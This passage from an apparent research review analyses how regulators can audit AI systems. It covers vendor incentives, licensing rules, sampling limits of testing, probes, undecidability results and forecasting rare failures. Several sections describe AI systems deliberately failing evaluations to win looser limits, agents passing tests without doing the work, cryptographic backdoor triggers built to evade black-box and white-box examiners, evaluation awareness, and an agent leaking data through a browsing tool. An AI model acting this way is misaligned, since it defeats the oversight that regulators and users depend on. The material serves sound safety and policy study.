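If switching vendors is expensive, a customer monitors less because evidence of a fault gives it little leverage. Regulators then have less evidence, and the vendor has less reason to reduce harm.

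In the worked example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing, and each unit of mitigation lowers that probability by the same amount. The best outcome for society is mitigation of 0.6, which eliminates the harm. Burnat and Davidson solve the model for three settings:

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
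| Customer locked in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The vendor meets the visible target in all three settings, so a regulator who checked only auditability would see no difference between them. Without an independent audit, mitigation is little more than half of what it should be, even when switching is easier.

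The audit accounts for most of the improvement. With no switching cost, the same equations give mitigation of only about 0.39. An audit strength of about 0.42, less than half of what the third setting assumes, would eliminate the harm even for a customer who could never switch. These numbers follow from parameters chosen for illustration and leave out the cost of the audits. The audit variable also represents added exposure to penalties rather than a particular kind of access, so an auditor who relied on black-box tests could provide that exposure if the tests produced evidence that the vendor could not suppress.

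Burnat and Davidson also consider liability based on outcomes rather than on evidence the vendor controls. This liability increases mitigation even when verification is weak. It is the same solution as charging the risk-neutral developer for harm, and it also requires that someone can attribute the harm and that the vendor can pay.

AI agents, like developers, may divert effort. In Pinter's model, an agent divides computing capacity between its owner's work and producing results that only look like achievements, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. A firm can pay for verification to make diversion less attractive. If all firms do so, however, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the effect. More verification therefore does not necessarily raise welfare, although a coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification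 can.

### Deterring bad providers from outside

When providers hide information, regulators need rules that make dangerous providers choose to stay out of the market. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator with only black-box access can do this without driving away providers that comply. In their model, a provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn, depending on how its system performs in tests. Under a perfect rule, no non-compliant provider can expect to earn more than the fee from any licence, while every compliant provider can expect to do so from at least one.

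An ordinary pass mark can leave non-compliant providers with a reason to apply. Suppose a non-compliant system passes by luck with probability *α*, entry costs *C*, and a pass gives access to a market worth *R*. The provider expects to profit whenever *αR* is greater than *C*. With a fee of $1 million and a market worth $1 billion, even a 0.2% chance of passing makes the attempt worthwhile. A stricter test helps, but it may also fail so many good systems that compliant providers stop applying.

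Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect rule exists only if the set of non-compliant distributions of test results is closed, meaning it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning any mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. The proof uses the fact that expected earnings from a mixture are the average of the expected earnings from its parts. So if two providers cannot recover the fee under any licence, neither can a provider whose results are a mixture of theirs.

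A small example shows how a rule can break this condition. Suppose that honest, acceptable models fail a safety test 30% of the time. A model that fails 50% of the time is unsafe, and one that fails only 10% of the time has memorised the test. The regulator wants to exclude the models with failure rates of 0.1 and 0.5 and admit the one with 0.3. It runs one trial and lets the provider earn *a* after a pass and *b* after a failure. The expected earnings are

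- 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* for the memorising model
- 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* for the unsafe model
- 0.7*a* + 0.3*b* for the acceptable model

The third line is halfway between the other two, so if neither bad model can recover the fee, the acceptable model cannot either, whatever the values of *a* and *b*.

A second trial solves this version of the problem. Suppose the fee is 9 and a provider earns 8 if its model never fails, 14 if it fails once and nothing if it fails twice. The provider of the memorising model expects to earn 0.81 × 8 + 0.18 × 14 = 9, and the provider of the unsafe model expects 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 14 = 9, so neither makes a profit. The provider of the acceptable model expects 0.49 × 8 + 0.42 × 14 = 9.8, so it enters. Two trials provide more information than an average failure rate because the three models also differ in how often they fail exactly once.

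The developer can respond by putting both bad models behind one interface and choosing between them at random for each query. This combined system has a 30% chance of failing each trial, independently of the others, just as the acceptable model does, so no number of trials can distinguish the two. It also has expected earnings of 9.8. An inspector who could see how the system routes queries would distinguish it from the acceptable model immediately.

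This deception is harmless if the regulator cares only about the failure rate. The mixture is then as safe as the acceptable model, and the regulator should admit it. But if the regulator was using the 30% as a sign of something else, such as whether the developer had trained on the test, admitting the mixture is a mistake.

Repeated testing works more reliably for requirements based on an average, such as a minimum average score. For these, Singh and colleagues describe a licence whose value depends on the provider's bets that its score will exceed the threshold. The value rises after good results and falls after bad ones. A non-compliant provider cannot expect to gain from any betting strategy, however many results come in, but a compliant provider that bets sensibly can expect to gain if the regulator collects enough independent results.

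When the regulator can specify the non-compliant distributions explicitly, Singh and colleagues use a different licence. Its value grows when the results are more likely under the distribution that the provider declares than under the closest non-compliant one. They tested it on two image classifiers that sorted land birds from water birds. The regulator wanted to prevent classifiers from relying on the background of the photograph, which one tended to do much more than the other. Providers paid an entry fee of 15 and could earn at most 250. After 300 initial samples, the licence for the compliant classifier grew to the maximum, while the value of the other licence never covered the entry fee.

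Checklists that require a system to meet every one of several standards are more troublesome. The non-compliant set is then the union of the sets that fail each standard, which is usually not convex even if each of those sets is. Suppose a system must be at least 70% accurate for each of two groups of people. One model scores 90% and 60%, another scores 60% and 90%, and both fail. An equal random mixture of the two scores 75% for each group and passes.

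The regulator can treat every mixture of non-compliant distributions as non-compliant too, which keeps out non-compliant providers but also excludes some compliant ones. Alternatively, it can replace the requirement with a similar one that meets the condition, such as a weighted average of the groups' accuracy. That average might conceal poor treatment of one group, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

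A fairness experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how this caution can deter compliant providers. The rule allowed a gap of less than 0.6 between two groups' average predictions, and the regulator offered a betting licence based on a convenient estimate that tended to exaggerate the gap. Providers with a true gap of 0.5 complied but could still find it unprofitable to enter. Providers began to enter only when the gap was down to about 0.45.

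The theorem also assumes that providers maximise expected profit. A cautious provider might stay out of the market even though its system complies, and a reckless one might enter despite an expected loss. Singh and colleagues warn that the cost of proving compliance could favour large incumbents.

### Choosing what a limited audit should measure

In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), Blattner, Nelson and Spiess study which properties of a complex system an auditor should measure when it can measure only a few. For example, a lender uses an algorithm too complicated for a regulator to understand fully, and the lender's interests partly differ from the regulator's. The regulator can require a simple algorithm that it understands completely, or allow a complex one and examine a summary of it.

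In one model, requiring algorithms to be simple is inefficient if the conflict of interest is limited and complex algorithms perform sufficiently better. The benefit of allowing complexity then depends on how the algorithm is summarized for the regulator. A summary of its average behaviour generally does worse than one aimed at the source of the conflict, such as excessive false positives or differences between racial groups.

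Average error rates fail to reveal the problem because a developer will depart from the regulator's wishes in the cases where it has a motive to. Suppose a lender handles 1,000 applications and the regulator expects a 5% error rate. The lender has a financial reason to make errors in 100 of the cases. It makes 14 errors there and 36 among the other 900, so its overall error rate is 5%. A regulator who checked only the overall rate would miss the 14% error rate in those 100 cases.

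The lender can even hide the problem by improving performance elsewhere. A developer of a general-purpose model could do the same by improving thousands of harmless answers while leaving a profitable but dangerous capability in place.

The result concerns which question an auditor asks, not how much access the auditor has, since black-box queries alone could measure errors in those 100 cases. In empirical work on consumer lending, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess found that complex models with targeted regulation could do better than simple, transparent ones for both the lender and the regulator.

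Their argument helps a regulator who knows where a developer's interests diverge from the public's. Commercial motives are often easy to guess. But a regulator has no such starting point when a system has learned an objective that its developer did not intend, and inspecting the internals may then help the regulator find out what to test.

### Review between training and release

Developers and regulators may also disagree sincerely about how dangerous a system is. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that Pigouvian taxes, the standard economic remedy, fail when beliefs about risk differ and the regulator cannot observe them. They find that staged testing followed by a decision about release does reach the social optimum.

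Consider a system that would bring its developer a benefit of 10. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that it would cause harm of 100, so it expects release to produce a net loss of 10 (20 − 10). A charge of 100 if harm occurs would deter a developer who agreed about the risk. A developer who thought the chance was only 1% would expect to pay 1 and would release the system. To make that developer expect to pay 20, the regulator would need to threaten a charge of 2,000. For a developer who put the risk at 40%, a charge of 50 would be enough. The right charge therefore depends on the developer's belief about the risk, which the regulator cannot see and the developer has an incentive to misstate.

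Charging 20 before release would avoid this problem, because the developer's own estimate would no longer affect the bill. But it would also stop the release of harmless systems, which the regulator believes are 80% of the total. To avoid that, the regulator needs to find out which systems are harmless.

Now suppose that a trial costing 1 reveals whether the system is harmful, and that the regulator allows release only if it is harmless. The expected social value is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, compared with zero for a ban and a loss of 10 for unconditional release. Any developer who thinks the risk is below 90% also expects to gain from taking part. The regulator does not need to know developers' beliefs, because the release decision depends on the trial.

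The advantage shrinks if the trial is unreliable. If it misses a tenth of the harmful systems, the expected value falls from 7 to 5.2. If it misses more than about 39% of them, testing before release is worse than a ban. The trial must also be safe enough to run, which excludes systems that could do irreversible damage in a limited test.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles were less favourable to testing alone in the 2023 version of their paper, which found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough to reach the optimum. Mandatory testing combined with liability for harm came close when testing was cheap. One weakness of review before release is that the developer has already decided how risky a system to build. A regulator can refuse approval, but the developer may have wasted years of work and may already be using the system internally.

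The staged approach leaves open whether reviewers should inspect the model's internals during the trial. A limited release may be enough when harm appears quickly and in ordinary use. If a system would misbehave only in rare conditions or after wide adoption, a limited release would reveal no problem, and the reviewer would need more thorough tests or evidence from the internals.

### When the AI system hides its own capability

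*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models AI systems, rather than developers, as the parties that may hide information. The person in charge does not know the AI's preferences or capabilities. Evaluations help because an AI can hide a capability by deliberately failing a test, but it cannot pass a test that requires a capability it lacks.

In the sandbagging example, the designer sets an upper limit on the AI's actions, such as how much it can spend. Suppose an AI purchasing agent knows the right amount to spend on a project, which is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1 million. It wants to spend a fixed amount more than that, and this excess is its bias. Its capability is the largest purchase it can make.

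A low limit prevents overspending but blocks large purchases that the project needs. If losses grow with the square of the error, the best limit for an agent whose bias *b* is known is 1 − *b*, or the agent's capability if that is lower. The designer doesn't actually know the agent's bias or capability, but does know how bias varies with capability.

Suppose first that more capable agents are less biased. A weaker agent can spend up to 0.7 and has a bias of 0.4, so the designer's ideal limit for it is 0.6. A stronger agent can spend up to 0.9 and has a bias of 0.1, so its ideal limit is 0.9. The stronger agent has no reason to underperform, since that would reduce its limit to 0.6. The weaker agent would like the higher limit but cannot pass the test for it. With evaluations, each agent gets the limit the designer would have chosen with full knowledge, so the designer doesn't need to inspect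 them.

If more capable agents are more biased, the evaluations become useless. If the weaker agent has a bias of 0.1 and the stronger one a bias of 0.4, their ideal limits are now 0.7 and 0.6, respectively. The stronger agent can get the looser limit by failing the test on purpose. With equal numbers of each, the designer's best option is to set a limit of 0.7 for both, which it could have done without any evaluation.

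The general condition is that the ideal limit must never fall as capability rises. This is a problem for policies that impose stricter requirements on more capable systems. Bergemann and colleagues cite such policies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and note that a strategic model could in effect choose how it is treated by adjusting its scores. Developers have a similar incentive, because a company facing expensive duties above a capability threshold has little reason to search hard for the prompts that would reveal its model's full ability.

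The claim that nobody can fake a high level of capability also fails if the model was trained on the test answers. A regulator who offered looser limits for high scores would therefore need to check the training data or keep the questions secret.

Another of their examples shows how much a designer might gain from knowing an AI's bias directly. Here every agent can take any action, so it can imitate any other agent in an evaluation. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, if biases are not too large, a single limit for all agents does at least as well as any menu of permissions, so the designer cannot learn anything useful by asking agents about their biases.

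The formulas give the size of the substitution gap in this case. If half the agents have a bias of 0.1 and half a bias of 0.3, the average loss with no limit is 0.05. The best common limit, about 0.78, reduces it to 0.033. An inspector who could identify each agent's bias would set limits of 0.9 and 0.7 and reduce it to 0.031. The common limit therefore achieves about 90% of the improvement from perfect inspection, or about 85% if the biases are 0 and 0.4. The gap is small partly because no agent in the example can do more than moderate damage.

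Bergemann and colleagues also find a way to control two biased AI agents almost perfectly without inspecting either. Both agents know the correct action, but each prefers an action that differs from it by the agent's own bias. The designer does not know the biases but knows that they point in opposite directions and knows the formula by which one determines the other. Each agent's reward depends on the difference between their actions.

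In equilibrium, the difference equals the gap between the two biases multiplied by *η* (eta), a small number that the designer chooses. Since the biases lie on a known curve, the difference is enough to determine both of them, and the reward schedule cancels each agent's motive to depart from the correct action. This all happens in a single round, without the agents reporting anything.

Suppose the biases are 1 and −1. Left alone, each agent would miss the correct action by 1, for a total squared loss of 2. With *η* set to 0.1, each misses by 0.1 and the total loss is 0.02. The designer can bring the loss as close to zero as they like by choosing a smaller *η*, which is why the result is nearly first best.

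A very small *η* would make the rewards highly sensitive to errors in measuring the actions. With *η* at 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the measured difference changes the inferred difference in bias by 0.1. The requirement that the two biases lie on a known curve is even stronger. If they can vary independently, the difference between the actions no longer identifies them, and Bergemann and colleagues leave the best design for that case open. A regulator would probably need to inspect the internals of many systems before trusting any such formula.

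### What regulators must know and be able to promise

The models differ most in how much variation they allow and in what the regulator has to promise in advance:

| Model | What is hidden | What the regulator must know | What it must commit to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | The distribution of a system's test results | Which distributions are non-compliant | A fee and earnings that depend on results |
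| Blattner, Nelson and Spiess | Most details of a complex algorithm | Where the developer's interests diverge | Limits on the targeted behaviour |
| Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles | Developers' beliefs about risk | How to interpret the trial | Release only after a good result |
| Bergemann and colleagues, spending limits | An AI's capability and bias | How bias varies with capability | A limit for each evaluation result |
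| Bergemann and colleagues, two agents | Both agents' biases | The curve that connects them | Rewards that depend on both actions |
| Burnat and Davidson | Evidence of harm | The level of risk | Penalties and independent audits |

Singh and colleagues need the convexity condition because they allow systems to differ in almost any way that affects test results. Bergemann and colleagues reach the full-information outcome by assuming that a single number, capability, determines everything else about the AI. A regulator who had seen only a few advanced systems would find it hard to justify that assumption.

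Burnat and Davidson's model has only one vendor, and everyone knows how risky its system is, yet the visible target still produces too little mitigation. So although limited heterogeneity makes a flat tax work well when harm is fixed, it is not enough when developers can reduce harm in ways that regulators cannot verify.

A regulator can commit to a limit most easily when it would want to keep that limit anyway. If more capable AI agents are less biased, the limit that rewards an agent for revealing its capability is also the one the regulator prefers once it knows that capability. If more capable agents are more biased, the regulator will want to tighten the limit as soon as an agent reveals what it can do. An agent that expects this will hide its capability, so the regulator has to promise not to use what it learns. A safety regulator might find it hard to make this promise and even harder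 to keep it.

A regulator may be tempted to allow a system's release even after a bad trial, because by then the developer has spent its money, and investors, customers and perhaps the government want the product. If developers expect the regulator to do so, they have less reason to build a safer system.

Inspection also requires a commitment to keep auditing. In Burnat and Davidson's third setting, the threat of an audit leads the vendor to eliminate the harm, and the customer stops monitoring. The auditors then find nothing wrong year after year, which makes their budget an obvious target for cuts. If the audits stopped and the vendor noticed, its mitigation would fall back to 0.33.

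## How much testing can reveal about a model

The economic models take the reliability of a test as given. In practice, it depends on how often the test inputs trigger a behaviour and how closely they resemble real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in 1,000 and an examiner draws test inputs at random. Each test has a 99.9% chance of coming out clean. After 1,000 tests, the examiner still has a 37% chance of having seen nothing wrong. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tests, and cutting it to 1% takes about 4,600. If the behaviour occurs at a rate *ε* and the examiner accepts a chance *η* of missing it, the number of tests needed is roughly

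*m* = ln(1/*η*)/*ε*

where ln is the natural logarithm. A behaviour that is ten times as rare needs ten times as many tests.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, a regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That could still mean nearly 1,000 failures in a million uses. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the regulator would need 3 million tests without a failure, which is feasible if a program can score the answers but not if an expert has to read them. The tests also have to be independent, because 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions may reveal little more than the 30 questions would.

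### When real use differs from the tests

Random testing measures how a model behaves on inputs like those in the test, but real inputs may differ. In Srivastava's hidden-context model, an AI system has an internal switch that some inputs turn on. While the switch is off, the system behaves exactly like a safe one. The inputs that turn it on, called triggers, make up a share *ε* of test inputs and a larger share *δ* of inputs in use. For example, a self-driving car may have had almost no testing in snow, but an owner in a snowy region drives it through snow on nearly every trip.

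Suppose half of all inputs in use are triggers and an unsafe system does harm on every one. The risk per use is then 50% for the unsafe system and zero for a safe one. If the tests happen to include no triggers, both systems give the same results. An examiner who then estimates the risk at 25% is wrong by 25 percentage points in either case, and no other estimate does better on average. For an examiner who draws *m* inputs from a fixed test distribution, Srivastava proves that the expected error for at least one of the two systems is no smaller than

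(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)ᵐ

where *L* is the extra harm on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. If triggers make up one test input in 10,000, the minimum error after 1,000 tests is about 11 percentage points. After 30,000 tests it is about 0.6. But the examiner has to know *ε* to work out how many tests are enough, and a clean result doesn't reveal it. *ε* could be zero because the system is safe or because nobody thought to test it in snow.

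An examiner might do better by choosing each question in light of earlier answers. After an odd answer about ice, for example, the obvious next step is to ask about snow. Srivastava removes this advantage by scattering the triggers at random, so that every input is equally likely to be one and earlier clean answers give no clue to where they are. However clever the questions are, *m* of them find a trigger with a probability of at most *mε*. The minimum error is then

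(*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*)

This bound is far weaker than the one for fixed testing, because *ε* has replaced *δ*. Triggers scattered evenly over all inputs are, on average, as rare in use as in tests. With the same figures as before, the bound guarantees an error of only about 0.002 percentage points, and an examiner who guessed that the risk was zero would be off by about 0.01 percentage points. The result therefore matters mainly when one failure in 10,000 uses would be unacceptable.

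Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers that can be common in use but practically impossible for even a clever examiner to find. The method relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the system misbehaves when the function turns the second part into the first. If each part is 128 bits long, a random input has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being a trigger. But someone with the key can calculate a matching second part for any first part, so every input in use could be a trigger. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, no efficient black-box examiner can tell this system from a safe one appreciably better than by guessing.

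The proof assumes that the examiner cannot calculate the function. An examiner who could would only need to choose a second part and calculate the first to have a trigger. The system performs this calculation, so an inspector who found the part that does it, and could run it, could produce a trigger that no amount of outside testing would find. Finding that part may be hard, however. Srivastava expects such a trigger to leave no cluster in the activations and no regular pattern in the weights, which some standard detection methods look for. The scenario also requires someone to build the trigger deliberately and control the inputs in use, so it is more relevant to sabotage than to ordinary training failures.

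### The sample size claimed for white-box probing

Srivastava also gives a positive result for an inspector who has a probe. The probe's quality is

*γ* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of triggers that the probe flags, and specificity is the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. A probe that is right 75% of the time on both has a *γ* (gamma) of 0.5, and a coin toss has a *γ* of zero. To estimate the risk in use within an error of *r*, with a chance of at most *η* of missing by more, Srivastava finds it sufficient to collect

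*m* = 18/(*γ*²*r*²) · ln(12/*η*)

samples. With *γ* = 0.5, *r* = 0.05 and *η* = 0.05, the fraction is 18/(0.25 × 0.0025) = 28,800 and the logarithm is about 5.48, so *m* is about 158,000. The theorem asks for that many samples from real use and the same number again from the test distribution. The rarity of triggers does not appear in the formula, which makes it look as if inspection escapes the sampling limit.

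The comparison is unfair to outside testing, because the inspector has samples from real use and the black-box examiner in the earlier proofs has none. An examiner with such samples but no probe could run the system on them, score the harm and take the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Srivastava himself uses, the number of samples needed for the same accuracy is

ln(2/*η*)/(2*r*²) = ln(40)/0.005

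or about 738. That is less than a two-hundredth of the number in the theorem, and the probe-based method has to score the harm as well. The improvement over the black-box bounds therefore comes from seeing real use and not from seeing the internals.

The probe-based estimate also contains an algebra error. The method averages harm separately over flagged and unflagged inputs, then corrects for the probe's mistakes without accounting for the different sizes of the two groups. Suppose 10% of inputs are triggers, harm is 1 on triggers and zero elsewhere, and the probe is right 75% of the time. The true risk is 0.10, but the estimate settles at about −0.03, which is impossible because risk can't be negative. Taking more samples does not bring it within 0.05 of the true value. Weighting the groups by size removes the error, but the calculation then reduces to the plain average of the harm, which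 doesn't depend on the probe.

A probe may be more useful for detecting a behaviour than for estimating its risk. One confirmed failure proves that the behaviour exists, but estimating risk requires knowing how often it occurs in use. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 tests will probably reveal the behaviour, but measuring the rate to within half its value takes about 15,000. A probe can help with detection by picking out suspicious inputs for someone to read. Among 100,000 logged inputs, 100 of which trigger the behaviour, a probe that is right 75% of the time would flag 75 of the triggers and about 25,000 harmless inputs. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag only about 100 harmless inputs, so the method's value depends heavily on how accurate real probes are.

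Even an excellent probe of this kind reads only the activations that a particular input produces. If none of the inputs tried contains the trigger, the probe has nothing to detect, and the inspector faces the same sampling limit as the tester. Inspectors can avoid this limit only with methods that don't need the trigger, such as searching the training data or giving the model extra training, as Kane and colleagues did to expose hidden habits.

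Srivastava's results give a regulator at least as much reason to ask for records of real use as for weights. The records need not match current use exactly. If no event's probability has changed by more than 10 percentage points since the records were sampled (a total variation distance of at most 0.1), the shift adds at most 10 percentage points of error to the estimated risk. Before release, a regulator could use records from an earlier model or a limited trial, although people may find new uses for a more capable model.

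Other kinds of access can also reduce the amount of testing an audit needs. In the protocols of *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), an auditor who can only draw samples from a real population needs a number of samples proportional to 1/*g*², where *g* is the gap the audit has to resolve. If a generator produces the test records and the auditor can choose the random numbers it uses, a number of calls proportional to 1/*g* is enough. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 would take 100 calls instead of 10,000 samples. The extra access is to the source of the test cases, so the developer does not have to reveal the model's weights.

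### Predicting choices in new settings

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* ignores sampling error by assuming that an observer knows exactly how an AI system behaves in one setting. In its main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has correctly learned how well each works for its current patients, 40% of whom have a certain level of blood pressure. For that 40%, A always works and B works half the time. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

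The data don't settle whether A is the better choice, as it appears to be, because they don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment once the second drug had changed their blood pressure. Two causal models fit every observation equally well, but one implies that A would work for 80% of patients and B for 20%, while the other implies that A would work for 40% and B for 80%. An AI relying on the first model would choose A and an AI relying on the second would choose B, although the two AIs had behaved identically until then.

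The observer can still put limits on what the AI expects. A must work for at least 40% of patients and B for at least 20%. Either might also work for all of the remaining 60%, so the AI could expect anything from B being better by 40 percentage points to A being better by 80. If 80% of the original patients had been at the new blood pressure, A would work for at least 80% and B for at most 60%, so the observer could predict that the AI would choose A. In this example, the observer can predict the choice if more than two thirds of the original patients were at the new blood pressure.

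These limits depend on three assumptions: the AI chooses whatever it expects to work best, its beliefs about the original setting are accurate, and its goal is the outcome that the observer measures. The table shows how the range changes when one of these assumptions is weaker, or when the observer knows less about the new setting.

| Assumption | How much better the AI may think A is than B (percentage points) |
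|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | −40 to +80 |
| The AI's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation | −55 to +88 |
| The AI has its own idea of success, which agrees with at least 90% of measured successes | −64 to +82 |
| The AI's idea of success has no known relation to the measured one | −100 to +100 |
| The share of patients at the new level rises to 90%, for unknown reasons | −55 to +100 |
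| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows what | −100 to +100 |

In the rows with a range of −100 to +100, the observer has learned nothing about the AI's choice from its past behaviour. The range can narrow if the observer has seen the AI in several settings where some of the relevant conditions had already changed, or knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. If the AI ignores small differences between options, the observer needs a larger margin before ruling one out.

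An inspector who could read the AI's causal model would know which treatment it would choose, but the theorems do not show that anyone can recover such a model from a real system's weights. Here it is easier to tell the AI about the second drug and see what it recommends. The limit is therefore most serious for settings that an examiner cannot foresee or reproduce.

No amount of observed behaviour can settle some questions about an AI's beliefs. By one definition, a decision is fair if the person would have fared equally well under it had they belonged to a different group. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that any observed behaviour is compatible with an AI that believes its decisions are fair in this sense. Observation alone therefore cannot prove that an AI "intends" to be unfair in this sense. A regulator could still measure unequal outcomes, so the problem is greatest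 where the law depends on intent.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) makes a broader argument against governing AI agents by judging their behaviour, meaning their actions in the world, such as sending emails or changing databases. It relies on Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, which states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others don't. Compliance with a policy is such a property, so no algorithm can decide it for every program.

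*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains why no checker can read any program's code and always decide correctly whether the program is safe. Suppose such a checker existed. An adversary could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" and behaves well if the verdict is "unsafe". The checker would be wrong about this program either way.

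Rice's theorem applies even when the checker has the complete code. It therefore limits inspection as well as testing, and gives a regulator no reason to prefer one to the other. McCann acknowledges that analysing the code cannot solve the problem in general either. He calls a method behavioural if it is used to determine what a program will do, even by reading the code.

A better argument for inspection is that it can sometimes prove something about a particular program. Melo and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose last step forces its output to lie between 0 and 1. Someone who reads that step knows that every possible input will give an output in this range, while a tester knows only that no exception has appeared so far. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that Rice's theorem does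 not cover structural properties, such as the length of a program's description. For an AI agent, a useful structural fact might be whether it is connected to the internet.

Real computers are finite, which weakens the theorem but offers little practical help. As Melo and colleagues explain, anyone could determine how a network with a fixed input size behaves by trying every input, but a message of only 100 bytes has about 10²⁴⁰ possible values. This check needs only inputs and outputs, so in principle a black-box tester could do it as well as an inspector.

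Having a model's weights does not reliably make its behavior easy to verify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 result that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, although checking a claimed failure is easy. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete for networks only four units wide. These are worst-case results, so a developer may be able to build a restricted system that is easy to verify. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) takes roughly this approach by extracting simpler controllers from trained networks and verifying those. It does so after proving that no algorithm can take full descriptions of any two agents of a certain kind and work out how long the test inputs must be for agreement on them to guarantee agreement on all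 inputs.

McCann's remedy is to restrict what an agent can do, whatever its internals. The agent cannot act directly and has to submit each action as a request in a fixed format. A gate then checks whether the agent has permission. This check is decidable because it uses only the request and does not require predicting what the agent will do next.

However, a permitted action can still be harmful. A gate can establish that an agent may send emails, but not whether a particular email is fraudulent, which depends on its content. In one of McCann's examples, an agent hides sensitive data in a web address and sends it out through a browsing tool, which the existing filter does not check. McCann's gate would check the request, but it could stop the leak only by detecting the hidden data or blocking the browsing altogether. McCann, who works at Mashin, Inc., accepts that a gate will enforce a bad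 policy as reliably as a good one, and that developers would have to redesign most existing agent frameworks to use one.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

The impossibility proofs use systems designed to defeat the examiner. Srivastava states that his bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models contain hidden contexts. In many ordinary models, a query that rarely produces a bad answer may resemble others that produce one more often, and an examiner can use that resemblance.

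Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a specified bad output, even when that probability was tiny. They then looked at how the highest probability grew as they added queries. Suppose it is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The highest probability among 100,000 queries would then be about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. An examiner who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would probably have seen no failures.

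The team tested the method on queries seeking instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests of the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution forecast too low a value 72% of the time.

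Most of the experiments behind these forecasts used the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, not just its answers, and an ordinary user may not see those probabilities. The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they rely on the ten highest probabilities in the test, so an unusual test set can make them inaccurate. The method would fail completely against a cryptographic trigger, because the model's behavior on other inputs would give no sign of it.

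The objection to worst-case reasoning is therefore persuasive for common kinds of misuse, where the examiner knows what to look for and failures become more likely gradually. It is less persuasive if someone may have planted a trigger, or if the model can recognise a test. This ability, called evaluation awareness, could make a behaviour rare in tests and common in use, even if nobody designed it that way.

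### Why drug trials can do without a mechanism

Drug regulators often approve a medicine without knowing exactly how it works. Psychiatrists still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood, for example, but controlled trials show that it does. These trials measure a drug's effects without examining how it produces them, which makes them comparable to black-box testing of a model.

Drug trials can support approval because researchers recruit patients like those who will take the drug. If they leave out pregnant women or people with kidney disease, the results may not apply to those groups. The drug also does not react to being tested. Patients may feel better simply because they are in a trial, but researchers can measure that effect with a control group. A control group does not solve the equivalent problem for a model that behaves better when tested, because the product itself changes.

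The sampling limit applies to medicines too. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, although doctors might not recognise a single case as caused by the drug. The trial will probably miss a side effect that affects one in 100,000, so regulators continue to collect reports of side effects after approval. Relying on such reports is easier to accept for a drug than for some AI systems, because side effects usually harm patients one at a time and nobody is searching for ways to cause them. Once someone discovers an input that makes a model misbehave, they can use it against every copy.

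The conditions of a drug trial hold fairly well for a system that reads chest X-rays in hospitals like those where researchers tested it. They hold much less well for a general-purpose agent, because its users keep finding new tasks for it and some will try to make it fail.

Drug regulators inspect factories as well as reviewing trial results, because a trial of one batch is informative about the next only if the manufacturer makes both the same way. Retraining an AI model after testing similarly changes the product, so a regulator needs either new tests or access to the training records to find out how much it has changed.

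## Experiments comparing outside testing with inside access

Researchers can estimate how much inside access helps by running auditing games. One group trains a model to have a hidden behavior or piece of knowledge, and another group, or an AI agent, tries to find it with a limited set of tools. If auditors do better when they have the weights or the training data, the improvement roughly measures what outside testing misses.

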